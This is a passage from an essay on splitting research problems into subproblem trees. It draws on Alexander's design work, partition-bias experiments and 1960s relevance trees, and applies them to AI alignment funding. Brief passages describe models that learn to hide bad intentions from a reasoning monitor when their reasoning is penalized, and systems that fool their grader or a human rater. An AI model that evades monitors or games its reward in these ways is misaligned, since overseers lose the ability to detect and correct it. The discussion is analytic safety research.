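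Alexander's alternative was to list the requirements, mark every pair that interacts, and divide the list so that few of these links cross the boundary. The designer then divides each part the same way until the result is a tree. Alexander's main example was the redesign of an Indian village of about 600 people. He divided its 141 requirements, which had some 1,400 links between them, into four large groups and twelve smaller ones.

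The computer scientist Richard Gabriel (2023), in *Dawning Insights in Early Christopher Alexander*, tried to reproduce the village tree and failed. He found 50 clerical errors in the table of links, but also a more basic problem. One of Alexander's programs split the requirements in two at random, moved requirements between the halves one at a time as long as the score improved, then repeated this on each half. Gabriel rewrote the program and ran it 100 times on one of the four large groups. It produced 70 different trees, all with the same score for the first split. Two of them also shared the best score at the bottom, so even choosing by score would not give a single tree.

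Gabriel also found that the best first split of the whole village did not lead to the best splits one level down. This is a problem for top-down planning, because an early split can look right by itself and still force worse ones later. In a report on his later programs, Alexander had similarly written that a series of two-way splits leads to mistakes, and that the most natural groups of requirements often overlap.

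Alexander took up overlap in his next major work, *A City is Not a Tree* (1965). He defined a tree as a collection of sets in which any two sets either share nothing or lie one inside the other. He contrasted it with a semilattice, in which sets may overlap as long as the shared part also belongs to the collection. His example is a street corner in Berkeley, where people waiting at a traffic light read the newspapers in a rack at the entrance to a drugstore. The rack belongs in one group with the light and the pavement and in another with the drugstore, but a tree can have only one of those groups. With 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 sets of more than one element, while a semilattice can contain over a million.

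Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, helps people detect failures after training and learn which goals the training instilled. Someone drawing a tree has to put it under one of these subproblems and hide its value to the other, or list it under both as if it were two projects.

Alexander thought people draw trees anyway because trees are easier to hold in mind. Asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball, some people group the fruits and the balls, while others group the small round things and the large oval ones. He argued that nobody can picture both groupings at once. But he had no good city plan to replace the tree. He conceded that overlap alone can be chaos ("A garbage can is full of overlap") and that a designer has to find the right overlap. Alexander had used the graph theorist Frank Harary's method for finding tightly linked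 groups. Harary and Rockey later defended the mathematical analysis of cities in *A city is not a semilattice either* (1976), but rejected some of Alexander's arguments and his conclusion.

In a 1971 preface to *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, Alexander called the mathematics unnecessary, but he still told designers to look for independent parts, meaning small systems whose requirements are densely linked to one another and weakly linked to everything else. By then he expected them to find these systems one at a time, through experience, without first dividing the whole problem.

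### Two teams that both choose well

When subproblems are strongly linked, two competent teams can fail even on a very small problem. In this invented example, a training team chooses between two methods and a monitoring team chooses between two monitors. T1 penalizes a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, and T2 leaves the reasoning alone. Monitor M1 reads the reasoning, and M2 watches only the model's actions. The numbers are the value of each combination.

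| | M1: read the reasoning | M2: watch the actions |
|---|---|---|
| **T1: penalize the reasoning** | 3 | 6 |
| **T2: leave the reasoning alone** | 9 | 4 |

Reading the model's reasoning works badly under T1, because the model learns to keep its bad intentions out of what it writes. This worry is realistic, since in 2026 Google accidentally applied a training penalty that changed what a model disclosed in its reasoning.

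If the teams start with T1 and M2, the system is worth 6. The training team tries T2, gets 4, and goes back to T1. The monitoring team tries M1, gets 3, and goes back to M2. Each team draws the right conclusion from a sound experiment, but they never reach 9, because that requires switching to T2 and M1 together.

The outcome can also depend on which team moves first. From T1 and M1, worth 3, the training team can reach 9 by switching to T2. If the monitoring team moves first, it switches to M2 and the value rises to 6, but again neither team can then improve it by switching alone. A funder who looks only at the results will see steady progress followed by a plateau, and may conclude that the subproblems are nearly solved.

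The value of work on M1 depends on whether it is paired with T1 or T2, so no single number can express it. Switching from M2 to M1 loses 3 points under T1 and gains 5 under T2. Anyone who gives monitoring a single relevance number has to ignore this difference or average over it. Choosing the options with the higher averages happens to give the best combination here, since T2 averages 6.5 to T1's 4.5 and M1 averages 6 to M2's 5. But calculating those averages requires testing all four combinations, and the tests already show that T2 with M1 is best, with a score of 9.

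A tree with training on one branch and monitoring on another has nowhere to record this information. Simon noticed the same weakness in outlines, which can show how the main parts are related but tend to leave out the links between details in different parts.

### Judging every pair

The forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised a remedy called cross-impact analysis in 1966, and Gordon and Hayward described early trials in 1968. Experts first estimate the chance of each event. Then, for each pair of events, they judge how much the occurrence of one would raise or lower the chance of the other. A computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the chances of the others, and repeats these steps until it has settled every event. After many runs, each event's revised chance is the share of runs in which it happened.

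These judgements can change a plan considerably. The funder in the earlier example gave specification a 0.9 chance of success, instilling 0.5 and detection 0.8, and assumed that success on one did not affect the others. Suppose instead that detection has a 0.85 chance of success if specification succeeds and 0.35 if it fails. Detection's overall chance of success is still 0.8, but at an OR node the chance that everything fails rises from 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.0325. This is more than three times as high because detection is now more likely to fail when specification fails.

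The work of judging every pair grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of n items has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three subproblems have 3 pairs and the CIA's 43 Soviet objectives have 903. At a minute a pair, those would take one expert about 15 hours. Alexander's 141 requirements have 9,870 pairs, which would take about four working weeks. The number of judgements doubles if the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A. Planners were reluctant to do this, and in 1972 they were still treating projects as independent.

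Even a complete set of pairs can miss interactions that appear only among three items, and 43 items have 12,341 groups of three. Cross-impact analysis also deals with events that either happen or don't, while the two teams were choosing between methods. To find the teams' 9, experts would have to value every combination of options, which means four judgements for each pair of subproblems with two options each.

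A good way to reduce the work is to check a sample of the pairs of subproblems that span each major fork. If many of them interact strongly, the fork is in the wrong place. This is better than judging only the pairs inside each branch. That would also make the work manageable, but it assumes that links between branches are weak, which is what judging pairs was meant to test.

### Outer and inner alignment

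*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the best-known division of the alignment problem. Training searches for a model that does well on a training objective, and it may find a model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective of its own. The developers' intentions can then be lost when they write the training objective (outer alignment) or when the model learns from it (inner alignment).

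This looks like a good way to divide the work. One team can write objectives while another studies training, and they need to share only the objective. The second team would handle the program that learned to follow a red arrow through a maze, since its developers had rewarded the right thing.

In his essay against the split, the subject of the CHAI notice, Alex Turner describes how strongly the halves depend on each other. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to make diamonds and grades its plans by how many diamonds each seems likely to produce. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the system cares only about high grades. It will look for plans that fool the grader, so the grader must have no exploitable errors on any plan the system can think of. Turner is 95% confident that training objectives for real-world tasks will always have such errors.

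Solving the inner half therefore makes the outer half much harder. A system that simply wanted diamonds would have no reason to fool the grader, and a rough grader might have been enough to train it. Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. That reward doesn't describe what the trainer wants, but it works as a step in training. A team whose only job was to write objectives that captured the goal would have no reason to propose such a reward.

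Turner also finds evidence in people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximize the reward signals in his brain, though those signals helped form his loyalty. In the terms of the split, all the human values anyone has observed are failures of inner alignment. This evidence is modest, because artificial networks may learn differently from brains. Turner puts its strength at about one bit, meaning it roughly doubles the odds against the split.

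Defenders of the split can reply that developers control the training objective far more directly than what a model learns to value, so it makes sense to put as much of the goal as possible in the objective. Turner accepts the premise, and agrees that in chess it is fine to reward a program for winning and leave the rest to training. The equivalent of Simon's click in chess is that a program can check a win exactly, so the developer knows the objective is right without studying how the player learns. Nobody has a comparable check for a goal such as protecting people.

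Another defence is that the objective need not be perfect. Paul Christiano, commenting on a draft of Turner's essay, said that the reward only has to track the true value of actions in situations the system can reach, closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. But the situations a system can reach and the differences it can predict depend on the system that training produces, so the team writing the objective still needs to know what the other team is building.

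Hubinger has given up part of the original framing, writing that its "biggest mistake" was to presume that developers should find an aligned objective and then train a model to optimize it. He also gave Turner a looser definition, which they discussed using the example of a system trained to collect gold coins. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the system seems to have reached a coin. The system could fool this person with a fake video, but that doesn't matter if training gives it a lasting desire for gold coins. Turner found this version compatible with his own approach, but they still disagreed about the practical risk. Hubinger thought developers would probably need more feedback to rule out deception or a desire for silver coins.

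The looser version is easier to defend, but it no longer cleanly separates the two teams' work. Whether a person behind glass is a good enough source of reward depends on what training on that reward tends to produce, which is what the inner team studies. Christiano had already said in his AXRP interview that people can't generally look at a system and label one part outer and another inner. He used the terms mostly for a two-step plan, in which developers first find a good objective and then build a system that adopts it. The split is therefore reasonable for organizing work on that plan, but poor for organizing a whole field in which other researchers follow different plans.

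The essay is less convincing as a case that alignment is easier than people thought. Turner says researchers would still have to learn to control how feedback shapes a model's values, and he offers no worked-out method for doing so. Learning to do this may be as hard as the two problems he wants to drop. He also counts the long failure to find a safe objective as weak evidence against the split, but researchers would have failed in the same way if alignment were simply difficult.

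Good behaviour in existing models is limited evidence in this dispute, which is mainly about more capable systems that could find errors no human grader would notice. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. Their developers achieved this with imperfect training objectives, which fits Turner's view.

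### Four views of one confusion

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant went further in *Embedded Agency* (2018), where they presented the parts of their own division as views of a single confusion. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from the world, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant approached the resulting puzzles under four headings:

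- decision theory, or how an agent can compare its options when it is itself part of what it is reasoning about;
- embedded world-models, or how it can represent a world bigger than itself;
- robust delegation, or how it can create a more capable successor that still serves its goals;
- subsystem alignment, or how it can keep its own parts from working against one another.

An agent smaller than its world can't model that world exactly, and this limitation underlies all four subproblems. The agent can't calculate everything that would follow from each option, foresee what a cleverer successor will do, or check everything that a search process inside it might produce. Outer alignment belongs roughly under robust delegation and inner alignment under subsystem alignment, so on this view both stem from the same limitation.

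The four headings are more useful as places to look for the same missing idea, so a funder who gave each a quarter of the budget and expected four solutions to fit together at the end would have misread the work. Garrabrant's logical induction came about in a similar way, when one method turned out to have all the properties on his list. The claim that the four problems come from a single confusion could still be wrong. If someone completely solved one of them and the other three stayed just as puzzling, that would be good evidence that they were separate.

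### Checking a cut

A cut between two subproblems is sound if the best solution to each stays the best whichever solution the other team adopts. The cut between training and monitoring fails this test because M2 is the better monitor under T1 and M1 is the better one under T2. If T1 with M2 were worth 2 instead of 6, the cut would pass. M1 would then beat M2 by 1 point under T1 and by 5 under T2, and T2 would beat T1 under either monitor. The size of each gain would still depend on the other team's choice, but the ranking of the options would not, so each team could improve its own part and they would arrive at T2 with M1, which is worth 9.

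Researchers can run this test on outer and inner alignment by training a model with each of the 25 combinations of five training objectives and five training methods, then measuring how the models behave in unfamiliar situations. If the same objective performs best under every method, and the same method performs best under every objective, separate teams can work on the two problems. Testing the objectives with one fixed method, and the methods with one fixed objective, would take only nine runs, but it would not show whether the best objective changes under a different method or the best method changes under a different objective.

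An easier check is based on Alexander's lights. An observer who can't see the wiring can switch on one light and watch the others. If the light goes off alone, it has no connections. If a few others flash and then settle, it belongs to a small group. If the whole board keeps flashing, the system can't be usefully divided into parts. A funder can do much the same with project records by counting how many other teams have to redo their work when one team changes its method, and checking whether those teams are on the same branch of the tree.

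One clear reversal in these checks is enough to show that two teams have to choose together. Twenty-five runs without a reversal support the split only for the objectives, methods and models tested, and a more capable model may respond to a monitor in ways that weaker ones never did. When a split fails, the funder can keep the rest of the tree and fund the two subproblems as one project, with a single team free to change both parts at once.

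## Experiments on decomposition, weighting and search by objective

Dividing a problem helps with planning only if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole. Psychologists and forecasters have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with questions whose answers they could look up.

### Estimating a whole from its parts

In a 1975 experiment, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues asked people how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some participants answered directly. Others estimated the country's population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a Polaroid camera and the number of packs each of those families used. The researchers then calculated the total from these estimates. The calculated totals were generally closer to the true figure than the direct answers.

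A decade later, Armstrong (1986) wrote in *Research on Forecasting* that the evidence for decomposition was still "meager", though he thought the advice to decompose seemed reasonable. He added that nobody had shown how best to divide a problem or which problems benefit most.

Donald MacGregor and Armstrong took up the second question in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They expected decomposition to help only when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about. In two earlier studies, it had improved accuracy on the nine questions that fitted this description but not on the other six. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made estimates worse on the other problems.

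Arithmetic explains this pattern. Suppose an answer is the product of three parts, and people typically misjudge each part by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of two. If all three errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of eight.

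People are very unsure about the chance of aligning advanced AI, which is a reason to divide the question. But participants knew something about parts of the Polaroid question, such as the population, whereas the chance that researchers will learn to instil a goal in training is hardly more familiar than the chance of solving alignment as a whole.

The errors may also go in the same direction, and dividing the question doesn't remove a general optimism or pessimism that affects every estimate. In the earlier example, specification, instilling and detection had chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, which gave 0.36 at an AND node. An optimist who puts each chance 0.1 too high gets 0.54, and a pessimist who puts each 0.1 too low gets 0.22.

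### Branches missing from the list

Planners could try to allow for missing branches by adding one called "other", but people give it too little weight.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published the experiment behind this finding in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

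When branches were missing from the tree, "other" gained only a small part of the weight that students with the full tree gave to those branches. It would have gained all of that weight if the students had allowed for what was missing. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, made the same mistake.

| Group | Branches missing | Weight on "other" | Weight it should have had | Share of the missing weight moved to "other" |
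|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 0.078 | – | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.140 | 0.468 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.227 | 0.611 | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 0.060 | – | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.215 | 0.441 | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest that expertise helped a little more than that. With the same branches missing, mechanics moved 41% of the missing weight to "other" and students moved 16%, although the groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough.

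A second study by Slovic and colleagues repeated the result and found that people with a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A short list of ways for alignment to fail may therefore lead readers to underrate the total danger, as well as the unlisted dangers relative to the listed ones.

The usual explanation is that people judge something as likely when examples come to mind easily, and a missing branch brings no examples to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity matters because a reader who sees no ignition branch may reasonably count some ignition faults as battery faults. That would be only partly a mistake, since the reader would be taking the headings to mean something different.

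Another experiment suggests that the list of branches itself affects people's judgments. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that neither ease of recall nor ambiguity can fully account for the results. One question was which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. People did not think the category "a school other than Wharton" was more likely when it also named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford, but the combined probability rose when each of those schools had its own branch. The participants had presumably heard of Harvard in either case, so the extra branches must have had an effect beyond reminding them of the schools.

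### Drift towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every item on a list the same share and then adjust too little for what they know. A group's total share therefore depends on how many items it is split into.

In one experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes collecting such judgements, estimated how large the society would be in five years. Half of them were given "more than 1,000 members" as one of five ranges, while the other half saw it split into four of the five. In another experiment, MBA students with training in probability predicted two stock indexes, the familiar NASDAQ and a Jakarta index that most knew nothing about. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) gives the median answers.

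| Outcome | Probability as one range | Probability as several ranges | Equal shares would give | Pull towards equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simple model. If e is the equal share, b is what a person would say without any influence from the list, and w is the strength of the pull, then

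judged share = w·e + (1 − w)·b

For the society, going from one range to four raised the equal share by 60 points and the answer by 15, so w = 15/60 = 0.25. These values are rough because different people answered the two versions, but they fit Fox and Clemen's conclusion that the pull toward equal shares weakens as knowledge grows but remains even among leading experts in decision analysis.

The same model applies to the alignment funder's tree. Suppose an expert privately thinks detection deserves 0.32 of the total, and has a pull of 0.25. If detection is one of three items, the expert gives it 0.323. If the funder instead lists testing and monitoring separately, making them two of four items, the expert gives them 0.365 together. With a pull of 0.5, the same split raises detection's share from 0.327 to 0.41.

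Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, measured the splitting effect on weights. Participants weighted value trees, which are relevance trees for comparing options by how well they meet several objectives. Each tree had the same three objectives, but divided them into three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. The effect appeared with several ways of collecting weights, but was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options and the researchers worked out the weights from those judgements. A funder might therefore do better to ask experts to compare complete research portfolios.

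These findings are about groups and don't establish that every person behaves this way. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, pointed out that averaging alone tends to move weights towards equality. Averaging the weights of the funder's two advisers, for example, gave an even split that neither supported.

Splitting can even lower an item's weight. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found changes in both directions, and suggested that people's numbers mostly reflect the order in which they rank the items. Suppose an expert gives three items 3, 2 and 1 points, so the top one gets 50% of the total. The funder then splits the top item in two, and the expert ranks both halves below the other items. With points of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the halves together get 30% of the total. If the expert had ranked both halves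 first, they would have got 70%. So a planner can't safely assume that every longer branch has too much weight and reduce it by a standard amount.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes estimating the correction from the judgements themselves, on the assumption that people start at equal shares and adjust too little. In the simple model above, the planner would have the same items weighted under two different trees, calculate w, and solve for b. For the society's membership, this gives a probability of about 9%, which is below both of the members' answers. The correction is only as reliable as the assumption that people drift towards equal shares, and the evidence on ranking shows that some may be doing something else.

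### How well the effect holds up

In an earlier experiment, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked the same question in two ways. When they asked for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), the median answer was 0.30. When they asked for the chance that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, the median was 0.15, close to one in seven.

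Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, registered their methods in advance and repeated four of these studies online with 603 Americans. They confirmed most of the effects on probability judgements, though the effects were weaker. But they found no consistent support for the one study in which people made a choice. In the original version of that study, 23% of people took a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested many. Funders have to make choices, so this failure matters more here than one result among several normally would.

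Results on consumer choice are mixed too. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping affected how people divided money among beneficiaries and chose items from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with relevant experience. In *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated one of the experiments, in which people picked sweets from several bowls. They tested 300 participants across three versions and found no clear effect, but Ding and Feldman mention another replication of the same work that succeeded.

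Grouping had a much larger effect when people chose a single item. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein showed 299 people menus of six items in two categories, such as three animal charities and three environmental ones. They listed each item in one category on its own line and put the other category's three items together on one line. Participants knew that some of them would receive what they chose. When the animal charities had separate lines, 85% of participants chose one of them, compared with 53% when they shared a line. Across four kinds of menu, separate lines raised a category's share of choices by 36 percentage points.

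Someone who picks a single option isn't dividing anything into equal shares, so Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for another explanation for the layout's effect. Their later experiments supported the idea that people treat the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. Someone choosing one alignment project from a funder's list could similarly take a detailed branch as a sign of where the field is going. UK AISI warns that longer entries in its list are not more important, which is a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments tested whether such a warning works.

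### When exact weights hardly matter

Distorted weights would do little harm if a wide range of weights led to much the same decisions. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had evidence for this from prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared "proper" models, whose weights best fit past data, with "improper" models, which use cruder weights, such as equal ones.

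In one of his cases, judges and models used the same few facts about applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon to predict how the faculty would later rate them. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A model with fitted weights reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to, and a model with equal weights reached 0.48. Equal weights can do better because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample.

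An even cruder model subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) reports that the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples. Armstrong's review similarly found that forecasting accuracy depended little on precise estimates of each factor's effect, provided that forecasters chose a small set of reasonable factors and got the direction of each effect right. Equal weights were sufficient when they combined several forecasts.

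The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a funder scores many projects on harm avoided and urgency, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out. Totals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then have a correlation of 0.98 with totals based on equal weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation is still 0.86. Changing the weights may reorder projects with similar totals, but a strong project stays well above a weak one.

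Weights matter much more when projects that do well on one criterion do badly on the other. The funder's three subproblems fit this pattern, since specification ranks first on harm and last on urgency. If the correlation between the two criteria is −0.9, totals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have a correlation of only 0.75 with equally weighted totals. Such trade-offs are probably common on a shortlist, because projects that are poor on both criteria are rarely shortlisted.

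Dawes's result also depends on having a good list. Equal weights do nothing to correct for splitting an item, so detection gets a third of the total weight when it is one item of three, and half when it is split into two items of four. His models also add their inputs, while an AND node multiplies chances of success. And he could confirm that his inputs were useful by checking his models against grades and ratings. A funder is probably right to stop arguing over whether a branch should get a weight of 0.30 or 0.35, but should use the time saved to ask what the list omits and whether two of its items are really one.

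### Searching without an objective

Researchers who experiment with weights take the goal for granted. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley questioned whether aiming at the goal is the best way to reach it. They evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their software tested many programs, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this for up to 250,000 trials.

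One version of the search rewarded programs for finishing close to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded programs for finishing far from where earlier ones had finished. Both succeeded in an easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In a harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3, no better than choosing programs at random, which succeeded in 4.

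The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the exit. Programs that entered one scored better than programs that started on the real route, which first led away from the exit. The search by objective therefore kept improving programs that could never get out. Novelty search also explored the dead ends, but finishing in one soon stopped being new, so it moved on to other parts of the maze.

This is good evidence that a plausible measure of progress can be worse than useless, but it is weaker evidence against subproblem trees, because the failed search had no subgoals. It measured only the straight-line distance to the exit. Someone who knew the correct route could have rewarded programs for reaching each turn, and a good tree is meant to provide subgoals of this kind. In a field like alignment, nobody knows the route, so a planner may choose subgoals that all lead to a dead end.

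Novelty search also had advantages that human researchers lack. Each trial took almost no time or effort, and the software detected a solution as soon as a robot reached the exit. The walls also limited the number of new places a robot could find. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into open space, and novelty search succeeded in only a handful of 100 runs, hardly more than the search for the exit did. Research has few such limits. People could write endless new papers about AI, and most would do nothing for alignment.

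Brian Woolley and Stanley studied a case slightly closer to human discovery in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by picking those they liked and letting the software vary them. Some visitors had arrived at recognizable objects without planning to. When Woolley and Stanley made such a picture the target and rewarded similarity to it, the software often failed to find it again. A picture's early ancestors often looked nothing like it, so a search based on resemblance would have thrown them away. However, the targets were all pictures people had already found by browsing, which biases the comparison towards browsing. A fair comparison would also need targets that people chose in advance, including some that nobody had reached by accident.

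Later algorithms mostly combine novelty with an objective. Pugh and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting the Challenge of Quality Diversity*, compared methods that look for many different solutions and try to make each one good. The methods' performance depended on how closely the kinds of difference they looked for were related to quality. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) combined novelty with an objective in another way in *First Return, Then Explore*. Their program, Go-Explore, stores the places it has reached in a video game, goes back to one of them and explores from there, while keeping the best route it has found to each place. It made great progress on games where a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. These results support continuing unusual lines of work while still checking them against a goal, which is less drastic than abandoning objectives.

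### From experiments to research budgets

Of these tests, the one closest to allocating research money is about company budgets. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found from company records that firms with several divisions spread investment too evenly across them. Companies might do this for political reasons, since each division's head lobbies for money. So Bardolet and colleagues also asked experienced managers to divide capital within an imaginary firm, where nobody could lobby them. The managers still allocated capital differently depending on how the firm was divided into units.

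A research funder could run much the same experiment at little cost. It could randomly give half its reviewers a tree with detection as one branch, and the other half a tree with testing and monitoring as separate branches, then compare the budgets they propose. A large difference would show that the layout affected the budgets, but not which budget was better. None of the experiments on judgement or search followed a real research portfolio to its outcome. To learn whether a tree leads to more solved problems, funders would have to plan comparable programmes by different methods and wait years for the results.

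## Relevance trees in American defence and space planning

In the 1960s, American military laboratories and their contractors built weighted trees for real research budgets. Their experience is good evidence of how planners build a tree and where the arithmetic misleads them. It is much weaker evidence of whether the trees led to better research, even though the planners had many engineers to consult and computers to do the arithmetic.

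### PATTERN at Honeywell

Honeywell, which sold control and guidance equipment to the armed forces and the space programme, began building PATTERN (Planning Assistance Through Technical Evaluation of Relevance Numbers) in 1963. Sigford and Parvin explain that the company first intended it to help plan advanced development. A contractor has to decide which technologies to work on years before the government orders anything that uses them, so Honeywell had to anticipate what the country would want.

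Experts from several of the company's divisions began by writing a scenario, a two-volume description of the future on which all later judgements would rest. In *Selection of Mission Oriented Technical Programmes*, a 1970 lecture in Budapest, Szakasits said that such a scenario contains the aims for the coming decades, the problems experts expect on the way, and the solutions they recommend. With a shared scenario, experts who disagree about the weight of a branch at least have the same future in mind.

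The tree connected gaps in existing technology to the national goals of military and scientific pre-eminence. Hetman lists the levels of a typical relevance tree as goals, objectives, tasks, operational concepts, systems, subsystems and functional elements. One path might run from national security through deterring an attack, detecting missiles early, watching for launches from orbit, a warning satellite and its infrared telescope to the cooling of the telescope's detector. If nobody can yet cool the detector well enough, someone could fund work to close that gap.

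The company's representatives then made thousands of judgements about the tree, which planners turned into relevance numbers by the weighted sums described earlier. According to Szakasits's account, experts judged each item only by what it contributed to the level directly above, so a specialist in cooling didn't need an opinion on nuclear strategy. The criteria also changed from importance near the top of the tree to more practical matters lower down, such as whether the means were available and how long it would take to secure them. This made each judgement easier but the final number harder to interpret. A low number could mean that an item hardly mattered, or that it mattered a great deal and would take a long time to obtain.

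Experts also separately judged how many higher-level items needed each lower-level one. This helps with overlap, which Alexander thought no tree could represent. An improved cooled detector might serve both a warning satellite and an astronomical telescope, and a planner who looked at only one path would undervalue it. An alignment funder could similarly count how many subproblems need interpretability.

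Honeywell put the tree and its numbers on computers at several of its plants, where they helped local managers choose development projects within each plant's area of business. The company also took the method to NASA. Benfield (1965), who worked for Honeywell in Florida, produced *NASA PATTERN relevance guide. Volume III* in October 1965 under the company's contract with NASA. It is a guide for evaluating various Apollo technology experiments.

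It is not clear what difference any of this made. A plant manager could have the tree on a computer and still choose projects in the usual way, and a guide to evaluating experiments doesn't show that NASA followed its rankings. It is also unclear which projects Honeywell started or dropped because of the numbers, or when and why the company stopped using them. PATTERN shows that a large organization could build and maintain a tree with thousands of judgements in it, but not whether the effort was worthwhile.

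The method also relied on groups of experts, and contemporaries had reasons to worry about how groups reach a judgement. Martino and Oberbeck's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the proceedings of an October 1967 symposium in New Mexico, includes an experiment by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Ten graduate students in two groups of five answered 20 factual questions, half by anonymous questionnaire and half in structured discussions. Dalkey concluded that if the discussion groups had started by writing down private guesses, the median guess would have been more accurate than the consensus they reached by talking. An experiment with ten students answering almanac questions is weak evidence about how engineers judge missile parts, but planners could have collected private scores first with little extra effort.

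### The Navy's formulas

The armed services were developing their own formulas. The planning staff of the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory started on one in 1962. They valued each task for the weapons it might eventually support and for its contribution to technical goals not tied to any particular weapon. They initially divided the budget using linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix of activities within fixed limits.

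According to an editor's note in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the Navy had gone beyond trials by 1967 and was using a procedure described by Marvin Cetron and Donald Smith to allocate part of its research and development resources. The procedure used forecasts of what would be technically possible, such as a fuel-cell power plant with a two-year life by 1980. This is firmer evidence of use than anything known about PATTERN's effect on budgets, though it doesn't show that the Navy's choices improved.

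A second Navy method came from the Naval Ordnance Laboratory in 1968. Charles Trozzo of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advised the Defense Department, describes it in detail in *Description and Critique of Quantitative Methods for the Allocation of Exploratory Development* (1972). Exploratory development is the stage at which laboratories find out whether a technology works before anyone puts it into a particular weapon.

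The upper part of the laboratory's method was a relevance tree, though it was not called one. Planners weighted three kinds of war, then five kinds of target or support within each, then five military functions within each of those. This gave 75 combinations, such as close support against surface targets in a conventional war. The value of a combination was the product of its three weights. The level below contained specific development goals, which had their own weights.

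Experts connected technologies to these goals using "relevance numbers" that meant something different from Honeywell's. A technology scored 4 if forecasters expected it to fall short of what the goal required, 2 if they expected it to be just good enough, 1 if better than necessary, and 0 if the goal didn't involve it. Planners then scaled the scores for each goal to add up to one, so three technologies scoring 4, 2 and 1 would have shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

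These numbers reflected how much work remained, which is useful to know before spending money, but the scale was crude. A technology scored 4 whether it would miss the requirement by 1% or 50%, and in the example a technology that already exceeded the requirement still received a seventh of the weight.

The laboratory also estimated what money would buy. If X is next year's spending on a technology, it assumed that

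progress = 1 − e^(−X/D)

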